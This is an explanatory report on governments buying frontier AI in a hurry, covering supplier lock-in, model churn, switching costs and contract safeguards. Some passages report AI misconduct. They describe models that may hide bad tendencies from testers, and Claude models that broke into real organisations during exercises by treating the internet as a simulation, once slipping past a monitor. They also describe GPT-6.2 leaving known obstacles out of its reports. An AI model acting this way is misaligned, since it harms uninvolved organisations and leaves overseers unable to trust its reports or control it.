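METR (2026), an independent evaluator, concluded from this in June that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they could have learned to avoid detection. METR thought that ordinary testing before release could not settle whether they had, and that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. A benefits agency buying a chat assistant won't get that access, however long it spends on the purchase.

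Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is probably a smaller problem for tests of competence. A model that recognises a test form still has to read it correctly, although it could in principle do worse on purpose. An agency that tests with real past claims, inside its ordinary software, also gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness mainly undermines tests of honesty and restraint, which matter most when an agency lets an AI agent act without supervision.

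### When a test became a real intrusion

An AI agent can also do damage while it is being tested. In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a wrong setting had left the connection open. Anthropic found that one outside partner had built all the exercises, and that the models had run without the safeguards on its released products, as is normal in such tests.

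The models worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run. In the worst case, a model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation in their reasoning. After a fuller study, it concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

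In the worst of these incidents, the model treated the real world as a test and behaved worse, which is the opposite of the usual concern that a model will recognise a test and behave better. Unlike HealthCare.gov's faults, which mostly harmed its own users and owner, the wrong setting in these exercises harmed uninvolved organisations. This strengthens the prediction of security failures, particularly for an agency that rushes to connect AI agents to live systems.

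Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, that similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and that its normal safeguards would add protection. But setting internet access as intended isn't always enough to prevent such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had reported a separate incident in which testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions.

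When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, while two later models did so in 31 and 33 percent. Anthropic designed the exercise to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in everyday work. Anthropic's regular testing before release had included no similar exercise.

The incidents also provide some evidence against the prediction of poor records. Anthropic had kept transcripts of what its models did, so it could search 481 million of them and reconstruct events from months earlier. ArriveCAN's auditors, by contrast, couldn't establish whether some tests had taken place. But transcripts need careful checking. Anthropic's first search, of 141,006 runs, missed an incident from January, and one of its automated monitors would probably have missed the worst incident because it accepted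 the model's written claim that nothing was real. Transcripts of an agent's work also can't show why officials chose its supplier.

### A product that keeps changing

OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's system card on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covered updates to two other models on 7 October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and the GPT-6.2 card followed three weeks later. An agency that spent three months evaluating GPT-6 Astra would have finished after its successor appeared. By comparison, even the temporary security authorisation under which HealthCare.gov opened ran for six months.

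Some of the changes help the buyer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens, which should reduce a token-based bill. But the system card reports that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. An agent that can't open a claimant's attachment might leave that out of its summary. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that user feedback was mostly negative, because the model could solve very hard problems but struggled to work out what people wanted.

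An agency can often keep an older version for a while, but the supplier decides when to retire it. This strengthens the predictions that the agency will depend on a timetable it doesn't control and that each replacement will make its earlier tests less relevant.

Suppliers also decide what their models may be used for. Few governments had to negotiate such rules with the maker of a word processor, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over one. A supplier can also change a model's built-in refusals without changing the contract. OpenAI adjusted them for high-risk requests in GPT-6.2 after its tests showed that people could get round the safeguards more easily. A new version might therefore refuse a health agency's questions in an epidemic, as Claude once did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the agency would need the supplier's help when it had least time to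 negotiate. This makes agencies dependent on suppliers in another way, although the suppliers' rules might prevent some misuse after officials have relaxed their own.

Finally, many agencies may rely on one model. Suppose ten agencies each use a different assistant, and each assistant has a 5 percent chance of a serious fault each year. If the faults are independent, there is almost no chance that all ten agencies will be affected in the same year. If they all use the same assistant, the chance is 5 percent. Both cases average half an affected agency a year, but when a shared assistant has a serious fault, no agency can take over another's work. The SolarWinds breach was an earlier example of a shared weakness, so this is a difference of degree. However, a shared product needs only one repair, as when OpenAI corrected the fault that SecureBio had found.

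### Rival suppliers and nothing to stockpile

Competition is the best reason to expect less lock-in than in the older cases. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on its general index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a Chinese technology report from 极客公园, gives these scores and notes that OpenAI had just cut Astra's price by 20 percent. A supplier with rivals this close will find it harder to raise prices after a cheap first year.

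Astra and Fable have close scores but may not be interchangeable for every job. Astra costs about $4 per test task to run, while Fable costs $26.54. An agency that needed only what both models can do, but couldn't switch from Fable, would pay over six times as much as it would for Astra.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best models. A supplier can't withdraw a copy that an agency already holds, so the model is useful as a fallback and stays the same until the agency changes it. But the agency needs its own computers and skilled staff, or a company to provide them, and rules on foreign suppliers may exclude some models.

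The prediction that hasty buying leaves unused stock is weaker for AI that agencies pay for by use. British officials bought protective equipment for a demand they couldn't measure, and much of it was never used. An agency that pays by the token can stop buying when the crisis ends, without leftover stock. It can still waste money on AI agents that repeat useless steps. If it commits to a minimum purchase or buys licences for staff who never log in, it also takes on much of the earlier risk of paying for things it doesn't use.

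### Cheaper rewriting

Much of what ties an agency to a supplier is software that other people have built around the product. Rewriting that software has traditionally been slow. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months typically takes 18 months, or more than two years, because the old version keeps gaining features that the new one must copy.

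In 2026 AI agents did one such job much faster. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving the 535,496 lines of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others checking it for mistakes. They finished in 11 days at a cost of about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed a year. Willison (2026) later found evidence on his own computer that Anthropic's coding product was already running the new version.

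Sumner says the Bun team would never have attempted the rewrite without AI, because doing it by hand would have meant about a year without bug fixes, security fixes or new features. The realistic alternative was to keep repairing the old code.

The estimate of the time saved comes from Sumner, who works for Anthropic and used a model it had not yet released. Bun also had an unusual advantage in its tests, which made more than a million checks and were written in a third language, so they worked equally well on the old code and the new. Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. In the new language, the line was dropped from the finished product, although the developers' test builds worked normally.

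Few hurried government projects have tests like that. An agent rewriting ArriveCAN, whose testing records were mostly incomplete, would have had little to check its work against. Ownership is also an obstacle, because an agent could help the NHS rebuild tools that its staff had made on Palantir's platform but couldn't give the NHS the rights to the platform's code. Cheaper rewriting therefore weakens the lock-in prediction most for agencies that own their software and have tested it well, and those are probably not the agencies that bought in a rush.

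### One agency changes its model

Suppose the benefits agency that wanted software to flag incomplete claim forms now uses an AI agent for the job. The supplier announces that it will retire the model in six months. The agency can move to the same supplier's next model or to a rival's, which would do the same work for $320,000 a year less. The figures in this example are invented.

The agency's staff have spent a year tuning their instructions to the old model. It used to guess at unclear dates, so they added a firm instruction to refer anything doubtful to a person. The rival model is already cautious, and with that instruction it sends half the forms back. Staff have to find such problems and rewrite the instructions.

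The agency then repeats the evaluation on the same thousand old forms. The rival model gets 30 wrong, compared with 40 for the old model, but 20 of those 30 mistakes are on forms the old model handled correctly. Staff who had learned where the old model tended to make mistakes wouldn't know to check those forms. The agency should also add some forms with attachments that won't open, to see whether the new agent reports the problem.

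The agent needs access to the claims database as well. If the agency's current cloud company also offers the rival model, the agency can keep most of its existing connections and security evidence. Otherwise it must connect its data to another company's systems and obtain a new security authorisation. Staff may be able to keep a familiar interface, as the FDA's did with Elsa, but those who built habits around the old model's answers still need some retraining.

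| Cost of the change | Same supplier's next model | Rival model, same cloud | Rival model, new cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting instructions | $20,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Repeating the evaluation | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Reconnecting data | $0 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Security authorisation | $10,000 | $30,000 | $500,000 |
| Retraining staff | $30,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Running both models for a while | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
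| Total | $160,000 | $320,000 | $970,000 |

If the old model remained available, switching to the rival on the same cloud would take a year to pay for itself. Because the old model is being withdrawn, the agency must spend $160,000 even if it stays with its supplier. Leaving costs only $160,000 more, which the agency recovers in six months. The ordinary switching-cost rule treats staying as costing nothing beyond the higher price. With frontier AI, each forced upgrade makes the agency repeat much of the work anyway, which reduces the supplier's hold for a while.

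On a new cloud, the extra cost is $810,000, which the agency would need about two and a half years to recover. By then the rival will probably have replaced its model several times, and the price difference may have disappeared. For this agency, the cloud contract is a bigger obstacle to switching than the model is.

In a crisis, officials might skip the evaluation and the period of running both models. That would save $100,000 whichever model they chose, but they would discover the 20 new mistakes only after the agent had made them on real claims.

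## Is it safer to adopt AI early or to hold back?

An agency that has already changed AI models once has test forms ready and staff who know what tends to go wrong, while an agency buying its first AI agent has to develop both during the crisis that prompted the purchase. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) uses this kind of difference to argue that the US government should adopt AI steadily now, before a crisis forces it to hurry.

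### Vaintrob's argument

She starts from the claim that the government lags behind private companies and will probably fall further behind. In early 2025, private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and public-sector workers reported using AI less than most Americans. She expects the causes to last. They include a shortage of technical staff, old computer systems and the lack of reward for officials who try something new. Even a fixed delay can produce a growing gap. If AI became twice as useful every year, going from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, an agency that stayed one year behind would trail by 1, then 2, then 4.

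She argues that pressure to automate will probably keep growing, so an agency that moves slowly now is more likely to rush later. A conspicuous failure or a president's sudden decision to prioritise AI could set off the rush. When a critic asked why a failure would make officials want more AI, she said she meant failures like a foreign hack of government systems, after which the White House would demand quick modernisation. Officials would then have less time for security and testing.

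Vaintrob also expects a later rush to be more dangerous than one today. If a few companies come to dominate frontier AI, agencies will have less bargaining power. A wider gap in expertise would make suppliers harder to supervise, and more capable systems could do more damage if nobody had tested them properly. An agency that starts early can train its staff, test in stages and add safeguards as it goes. She concludes that early adoption is safer.

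By December 2026, events had supported only part of this. AI agents had become capable enough to break into real organisations during tests, but no supplier had become dominant. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also showed how much pressure a government can put on a supplier. So far, agencies that waited have not lost much bargaining power.

### Her warnings

Vaintrob's essay also describes how early adoption could backfire. People who control a government AI system might shape its behaviour in ways that others can't easily detect or undo, or use it to access sensitive data. Officials might accept less reliable work for the sake of efficiency, even where mistakes could do serious harm. An automated military process, for example, could escalate a conflict. Other countries might see American adoption as a threat and rush their own, and government demand could speed up the development of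 dangerous systems.

She adds that even steady adoption could make officials less alert to the risks, or make them want more automation than they can safely handle. She therefore rejects a general policy of speeding up or slowing down, and judges each measure by its effects on both speed and safety. She most favours measures that help with both, such as hiring technical staff and putting government data in order. She also proposes emergency measures in case adoption stays slow, including standby teams of outside experts.

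### Objections to early adoption

One critic found it plausible that gradual adoption is safer but complained that the essay offered no evidence. The same critic worried that policymakers who rely on AI in their own offices may hesitate to restrict it, because the restrictions would disrupt their work. For example, a government that used Microsoft Office for everything would be less likely to ban it if it turned out to be dangerous. Defenders of early adoption answer that a government with no AI experts of its own has to trust outsiders' advice on what to regulate, which could give AI companies even more influence.

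Another critic doubted that help prepared outside government would arrive in time. Officials would still have to approve it, buy it and train staff, which might take as long as developing something themselves. Ukraine is a partial counterexample, since its defence ministry was using Clearview's face matching within three weeks of the invasion. But Clearview offered a finished product for free, and the ministry had little time to check how accurate it was.

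Renee Dudley, the ProPublica reporter who investigated Microsoft's free upgrades and FedRAMP, sees the government's adoption of AI as a repeat of its move to cloud computing. The Obama administration promoted the cloud in nearly the same language that officials now use for AI. She advises caution about cheap offers, and the General Services Administration (GSA) now warns agencies that AI costs "can grow quickly" without controls. She also argues that cuts at FedRAMP have left security checks largely to the agencies and to assessors paid by the suppliers. If she is right, an agency that starts early may gain experience with a product without learning whether it is secure.

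In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) predict that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on the abilities of the models. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. Slowing down can give people time to shape a technology, they write, but preserving the status quo for its own sake blocks progress. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so the useful question is how to make trials faster without making them less safe. The same question could be asked about security authorisations and bid protests.

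### The case for faster buying

Supporters of faster buying say that caution can also do harm. The Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagining Procurement for the AI Era* (2024) argues that the British government's aversion to risk delays progress, and often raises costs, without reducing failure. The institute, a think-tank founded by the former prime minister, wants officials to give users unfinished versions so that failures happen early, stay small and can be corrected. It also argues that officials who choose familiar suppliers because they seem safe end up locked in to them. It proposes an Advanced Procurement Agency that would bring new technology into government more quickly and accept more risk in trials.

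HealthCare.gov is one of the institute's main examples, because its contractors built so much before anyone tested it with users. But officials had hired the main contractor before deciding what the system should do, so a faster contract alone would not have helped. The example is better evidence for testing earlier than for buying faster.

The institute estimated that AI could bring productivity gains of £40 billion a year to Britain's public sector, but such estimates deserve caution. In June 2026, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that a similar projection, of £45 billion a year from digitisation, was undermining the government's credibility and encouraging civil servants to think that over-optimism would be rewarded.

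American officials make a similar case. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration said AI could help deliver a "highly responsive government", according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). White House guidance encourages agencies to adopt AI faster and simplify how they buy it, but keeps earlier administrations' chief AI officers and public inventories of AI uses. FedRAMP 20x, a redesign of the authorisation process, aims to approve products faster and drop the requirement that an agency sponsor each one.

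Officials can also point to rules that make little sense for current technology. GAO found that even after the 2025 changes, federal purchasing rules did not define cloud computing and used a 20-year-old definition of information technology. Agencies start preparing their budgets a year and a half before the money becomes available, and a supplier may replace its model several times in that period.

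*Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump gave a simpler reason at the United Nations in September 2026, when he said that whoever wins at AI "wins". Vaintrob would also like key agencies to move faster, but she considers this kind of race one of the dangers.

### Is the government still behind?

The federal government uses much more AI than it did when Vaintrob wrote. Brookings counted 710 uses that agencies reported for 2023, about 2,100 for 2024 and more than 3,600 for 2025. The number of agencies reporting any use rose from 21 to 41 over the same period. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) also found significant growth in contracts.

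The largest agencies account for most of the increase.

| Size of agency | Average uses reported, 2024 | Average uses reported, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large (over 15,000 employees) | 114 | 211 |
| Midsize (1,000 to 14,999) | 32 | 48 |
| Small (under 1,000) | 4 | 5 |

These counts are rough. Agencies report their own uses, and some of the growth probably came from clearer instructions on what to report. Some agencies listed ordinary statistical software. The Defense Department doesn't have to report its uses, so the inventories leave out the part of government that Vaintrob thought was furthest ahead.

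A count of uses also doesn't show how much an agency depends on each one. Among uses whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60 percent were still pilots or had not been deployed. In August 2026, Breeden's *What AI's workplace adoption means for government agencies* described government leaders as still testing uses that were already part of everyday work elsewhere.

Vaintrob distinguishes between giving employees AI assistants and rebuilding an agency's work around AI. The government has largely caught up on access to assistants, since the OneGov deals made them available to millions of employees for almost nothing. It still largely lags in rebuilding its work around AI, particularly in small agencies. None of these figures measures private companies in the same way, so they can't show whether the overall gap is growing or shrinking.

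### What an early start is worth

A rough calculation with invented figures shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a crisis will force a department to expand its use of AI quickly. If the department has held back until then, the hurried rollout will do $100 million of damage through failures, security breaches and waste. If it has used AI steadily, its staff will have learned enough to limit the damage to $60 million.

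Starting early then avoids an average of $16 million in damage, which is 40 percent of the $40 million difference. It is safer if it does less than $16 million of harm before any crisis. If the chance of a crisis is only 10 percent, starting early avoids an average of just $4 million. The average is also $4 million if the chance stays at 40 percent but early use mostly teaches staff to rely on their supplier, so that the damage in a crisis falls only to $90 million.

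The calculation leaves out the everyday benefits of AI, which would favour starting early. It also assumes that a rush is equally likely either way, whereas Vaintrob thinks holding back makes a rush more likely. But a department that waits might be able to buy a cheaper and better-tested product.

### Does early use build skill or dependence?

Early use builds skill only if an agency has staff who can learn from it and stay long enough to apply what they learned. Brookings found that in 2024 agencies posted 318 technical job listings that mentioned AI skills. From the start of 2025 to the spring of 2026, they posted only 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. The two counts may not cover the same jobs, but hiring has clearly fallen. The 2025 federal job cuts probably also removed some recent AI hires, since new employees are easier to dismiss.

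Contractors built or helped build 72 percent of the deployed AI uses whose developer is known. For projects still in development, the split between contractors and agency staff is about even. Agencies may be building up their own skills and relying less on contractors for newer projects. They may also be able to build prototypes but need contractors to finish them, in which case the contractors gain most of the experience of running a full system.

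Agencies also have to record what they learn. The GSA had built a website for sharing lessons from AI purchases, but GAO found that four of the biggest buyers, including the Defense Department and the GSA itself, were not prepared to share theirs because their policies did not require staff to collect them.

An Agriculture Department technology official said that staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop to check an AI system's work (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). An agency that adopts AI early while losing the people who could check it becomes dependent on the system, as the critics fear. If the system failed in a crisis, the agency might not have enough experienced staff to do the work by hand.

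The evidence for skill is better where agencies used several products. After President Trump banned Claude in late February 2026, the health department could move its staff to other approved assistants within days, partly because it had started early. But it later asked to keep Claude without competitive bidding, which shows that having alternatives doesn't remove dependence.

An agency can do some of the most useful preparation without buying AI early. Britain's tax authority could build the furlough system quickly because its payroll data was already in order. Vaintrob recommends the same kind of groundwork.

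### How likely is a sudden rush?

Vaintrob calls a late rush worryingly probable but doesn't estimate the probability. Earlier crises suggest she is right to worry. The pandemic led states to rush to buy face matching and contact-tracing apps, and the SolarWinds breach led agencies to accept Microsoft's upgrades. Those agencies were already Microsoft customers, so years of experience with a supplier did not prevent a rush to its newer products.

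American hospitals had a similar experience with Epic's Deterioration Index. Many had the tool before Covid-19, so they could easily start using it on patients for whom it was untested. In the same way, an agency that already trusts an AI assistant to draft letters could end up using it to decide benefit claims. Early adoption may therefore make some kinds of rushed use more likely, though it also allowed Michigan's hospitals to test the index quickly.

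The expansion of 2025 and 2026 happened without a sudden shock. Vaintrob had written that the gap might not widen if AI became a top national priority, but that this could also set off a rush, and both seem to have happened. Federal agencies adopted AI early, but the military's order to make new models available within 30 days of release hardly resembles the gradual, staged adoption she recommends.

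If Kapoor and colleagues are right that organisations change slowly, there is also a limit to how fast a government can adopt AI. It can buy licences for a whole department in days, but it can't redesign the department's work that quickly. This could protect the public, because people would still make most decisions for a while. The protection would be weaker in an agency that had already lost many of its staff.

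### Does a slower review prevent harm?

In *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, calls procurement the "first line of defense" for responsible AI in government. Its *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) says too many state leaders plan how to introduce AI before deciding whether to use it at all. The Tony Blair Institute, by contrast, thinks much of the present caution only delays adoption.

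The older cases suggest that the length of a review matters less than what reviewers do with the time and whether they can stop the product. FedRAMP spent most of five years reviewing Microsoft's GCC High without establishing whether it was secure, and agencies used it throughout. SecureBio found a fault in OpenAI's model in 18 days, and OpenAI corrected it before release.

Some reviews can delay the discovery of harm. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, agencies need White House approval for certain surveys of the public, and Brookings reports that approval can take six to nine months. An agency that wants to ask claimants whether its AI agent treats them correctly could still be waiting when the supplier replaces the model. Similarly, a one-off security authorisation covers the system only as it was on the day of the assessment.

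Other requirements have little effect in practice. Agencies must report how they test and monitor "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for a decision with serious consequences. More than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already deployed in 2025 lacked some of this information. Some agencies may have run the tests without reporting them, but outsiders can't tell. Removing the requirement would not speed up these agencies much, since they deployed the systems anyway. GAO may eventually find out what happened, but it is still building its expertise. *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026) reports that GAO's strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 includes monitoring the government's use of AI and hiring AI experts.

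An agency can also test AI early without relying on it. The University of Minnesota's health system did this in 2020, when it ran the Epic index with the scores hidden from doctors and nurses. A benefits agency could run an AI agent on real claims for a few months while its staff made every decision. The agency would learn where the AI goes wrong before any claimant lost money, and its staff would still know how to do the work themselves.

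## Which safeguards would make crisis-time AI adoption safer?

An agency can learn where an AI agent goes wrong, at little risk, by trying it out while staff still make every decision. In a crisis, though, the agency may need agents for work it has never tried them on, such as repairing its own software after a cyberattack, with only days to prepare. Auditors have examined how several safeguards worked in disaster relief and pandemic buying, but most safeguards designed for AI agents are still proposals.

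### Officials who have practised

In 2020, British officials had to set up new buying teams and invent procedures as they went. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends that each of the UK's governments keep a pool of officials trained in emergency buying. Dunton (2026) reports in *Covid Inquiry* that at least 20 percent of the staff in each nation's central body for buying healthcare equipment would have to complete the training and a yearly refresher. If a body with 500 staff gave 100 of them a three-day refresher, it would use 300 working days a year, but none during an emergency. In July 2026 the government promised to consider the recommendations, without yet accepting them.

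The United States has tried something similar. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) tripled its contracting workforce, according to GAO's *Contracting during a disaster* (2015). In 2010 it created a Disaster Acquisition Response Team, whose main job is to handle contracts at disaster sites. The team gradually took over most disaster contract spending. But GAO found that FEMA still lacked a good way to prioritize its buyers' disaster work, according to a summary in Safeguard Properties' *FEMA Needs to Cohesively Manage Its Workforce and Fully Address Post-Katrina Reforms* (2015). FEMA's experience shows that a government can build such a team, but it doesn't show how much money the team saved.

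Officials who may have to buy frontier AI in a hurry would need some extra training in estimating token bills, limiting what an agent can access and running test cases.

Rehearsals could show whether the training works. Hallett found that the UK had never stress-tested its emergency buying plans in a pandemic exercise. An exercise might have revealed in advance that nobody in central government knew how much protective equipment hospitals held. This evidence is indirect, since nobody can know how 2020 would have gone if officials had practised.

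A useful rehearsal for AI would be switching off an agency's main assistant for a day. The US health department had to do this unprepared in March 2026, when it cut off Claude and asked staff on the same day what depended on it. A planned drill would slow work for one day a year, and the agency would learn what depends on the assistant before it needed to know.

### Contracts and tests prepared in advance

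An agency can award contracts competitively before a disaster and place orders under them on the day one strikes. This avoids both the delay of a competition during the emergency and the risks of a direct award to whoever makes an offer first. After Katrina, Congress asked FEMA for a strategy that used such advance contracts as much as was practical and cost-effective, according to the law's text on the legal site Counsel Stack.

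FEMA's use of advance contracts had mixed results. GAO reviewed the agency's buying after the 2017 disasters and recommended that it use and manage these contracts more effectively. In 2020 Congress ordered FEMA to report regularly on its progress, according to the legal code on GovInfo. Staff still have to keep advance contracts up to date and remember that they are available.

An AI supplier may replace its model several times between signing an advance contract and receiving an order, whereas a tarpaulin ordered under an old contract is still the product the agency chose. An advance contract for frontier AI should therefore settle lasting terms, such as discounts, data rights and help with leaving the supplier, and let suppliers add new models later. An agency should have such contracts with at least two suppliers. The health department's planned agreement with several AI suppliers could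 serve this purpose if it is ready before the next emergency.

The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency behind HealthCare.gov, has used a flexible contract of this kind for AI. It held an open competition and described the problems it wanted solved instead of specifying a product, so the winner could use AI capabilities that did not exist when the contract was signed. One resulting tool saves $3 million a month, according to *Case studies* by the Open Contracting Partnership, which promotes better public buying. The partnership adds that the government must be willing to trust its supplier. That trust carries risks, as ArriveCAN's vague work orders left officials unable to challenge the bills. A contract can let the supplier choose the method and still state how the buyer will measure the result.

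Agencies can also test and authorise models before a crisis. Test results go out of date quickly, but a good set of test cases stays useful for much longer. A benefits agency that keeps a thousand old claim forms with the correct answers can run a new model through them in a day or two. It should do this itself, since assessors paid by the supplier have a reason to be lenient. The evidence for testing is stronger than for most other safeguards. Michigan's hospitals found the limits of the Epic index by checking it on their own patients, and the American airport portals failed after officials skipped a field trial.

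Chile's national digital agency has built a "sandbox", a closed environment where officials check suppliers' claims before full deployment. Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns* includes it as an example. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, whose pandemic purchases auditors had criticised, has put its AI guidance inside the online marketplace where officials buy technology. It considers this successful, but says agencies in a rush still sometimes involve their technical and purchasing staff too late, which lengthens negotiations.

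### Outside experts on standby

Vaintrob proposes standby teams of AI experts who could join a government within days of a crisis. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act already lets US agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and some non-profit organisations. She also wants experts to prepare monitoring tools that agencies could use at once and standard steps for installing AI quickly.

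The teams would address the shortage of technical staff, but they remain a proposal. FEMA's response team is the closest precedent, but its members are government employees who already know the rules. Outsiders may need security clearances, which can take months, so they would have to be cleared before a crisis. They would also need practice with the agency's systems.

The Act does not cover employees of ordinary companies, which excludes many of the people who know frontier models best. It also keeps out suppliers' own staff who, like the consultants who came with Microsoft's free upgrades, have an interest in what the agency buys next.

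### The 150-day limit

The law that Congress passed after Katrina also contained a sunset clause for emergency contracts. The clause, published by FindLaw as *Limitation on length of certain noncompetitive contracts*, applies when the Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, responds to a disaster or terrorist attack. An urgent contract above the small-purchase threshold that is awarded without competition may last no more than 150 days, unless the secretary finds exceptional circumstances. The general federal rule allows such contracts to last a year.

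In 2015 GAO reviewed 13 of these contracts and found that eight had run past 150 days without the required justification. Thirteen contracts are too few to give a reliable rate, but GAO also found a likely cause. FEMA had left the limit out of its training materials, including the desk guide for its contracting officers, so some officials may not have known about it.

An end date is easy to write into a contract but hard to keep to if the agency still needs the product and has found no replacement. Under the switching-cost rule, a supplier can charge most when the buyer needs a short extension and cannot switch. An agency should agree on the price of one extension when it signs the contract, and start the next competition long before the contract ends.

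With AI, software can help enforce the date, though this too is only a proposal. An agency could set the agents' accounts and access keys to stop working on day 150 unless an official outside the project renews them and publishes the reason. Officials then couldn't overrun the limit by forgetting it. But the keys might expire during the emergency, so the agency would need a month's warning and a tested fallback.

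### Publication and a way out

British departments published their pandemic contracts too late for rivals to offer a better price, partly because staff had to gather the information by hand. The Inquiry wants all four UK governments to set up linked digital systems within three years to collect contract data automatically for publication. Until then, an official who fills in a standard form while agreeing on the contract can publish most of it the same week.

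Officials also need to label emergency contracts correctly. Government Executive (2019) reported that GAO could not determine the full extent of US contracting for the 2017 disasters, partly because Homeland Security had used the standard codes inconsistently. For AI, the contract notice should name the model's developer and any reseller, and list the systems its agents can change. If those details would help an attacker, the agency could publish only the supplier and price and send the rest to its auditor.

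Exit terms reduce lock-in but have limits. Under the NHS's contract with Palantir, an NHS body that leaves can take its data but not all the tools it built. An agency using AI agents needs to be able to take its instructions, test cases and activity logs as well as its documents. Negotiating this from scratch might take weeks, so a standard clause is particularly useful in an emergency.

### The budget office's memo and the GSA clause

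In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-22 on buying AI. Under the memo, agencies should protect themselves against vendor lock-in, for example with terms that let them move their data. They should also favour American AI and prevent suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. But these requirements don't bind suppliers until officials write them into contracts. The health department announced its sole-source award to Anthropic 18 months after the memo, so the memo alone did not prevent dependence.

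The General Services Administration (GSA) based a standard contract clause partly on this memo, as JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* explains. After criticism of its early drafts, GSA published a revised version in June 2026 and received more than 75 comments. It then adopted the clause as a class deviation, a change to its buying rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause will remain policy until GSA withdraws it or completes the rulemaking, which has no dates yet.

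Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the final clause covers chatbots, AI agents and other products in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data, and that GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of government-wide contracts in November. Several of the clause's terms address failures described above.

| What the contractor must do | Time allowed | Limitation |
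|---|---|---|
| Offer the new model alongside the old one before replacing it | At least 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one | Requires only "reasonable efforts" |
| Report a change that makes the model less accurate or weakens its safeguards | Within 7 days of identifying it | The change may already be in use |
| Pass on another company's notice that it will retire a model | Within 5 business days | The contractor can't delay the retirement |
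| Report a material breach of the clause | Within 72 hours | Some accidents will not breach the clause |
| Provide a summary of what an AI agent did | On a continuing basis | Covers only actions the system records |

Most of these details come from *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), which discusses what private buyers could borrow from the clause. The government may also run its own automated tests on the product as its staff use it, and may suspend the model at any time. Zava warns that the weeks for comparing models are wasted if the buyer has no tests ready.

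In an example Zava gives from the same month, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. OpenAI had scheduled Evals, its service for testing models, to close the same day. An agency that relied on Evals to compare Sonnet 4.5 with its replacement would have had to rebuild its tests in those two months. Agencies can avoid this by keeping their test cases in a form that doesn't depend on any one supplier's tools.

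Suppliers objected to much of the June draft. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for models it does not control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia complained that the draft would place duties on developers of open models who never see government data. A coalition of contractors said its members could not force developers to disclose an agent's intermediate steps (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). PSC, another contractors' association, asked GSA to phase the rule in (PSC, 2026).

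These objections have some merit. A company that resells Claude can forward a retirement notice but can't keep the model running. If the duties drive away most suppliers, agencies will have fewer products to switch to, which will worsen the lock-in the clause is meant to reduce.

GSA accepted several of the criticisms. The final clause extends duties only to subcontractors that handle government data and exempts fully open models from the requirements on foreign control. If GSA ends a contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor's share of the shutdown costs cannot exceed 25 percent of the order. A supplier that can't yet produce the required agent records may provide a temporary substitute and develop the capability later.

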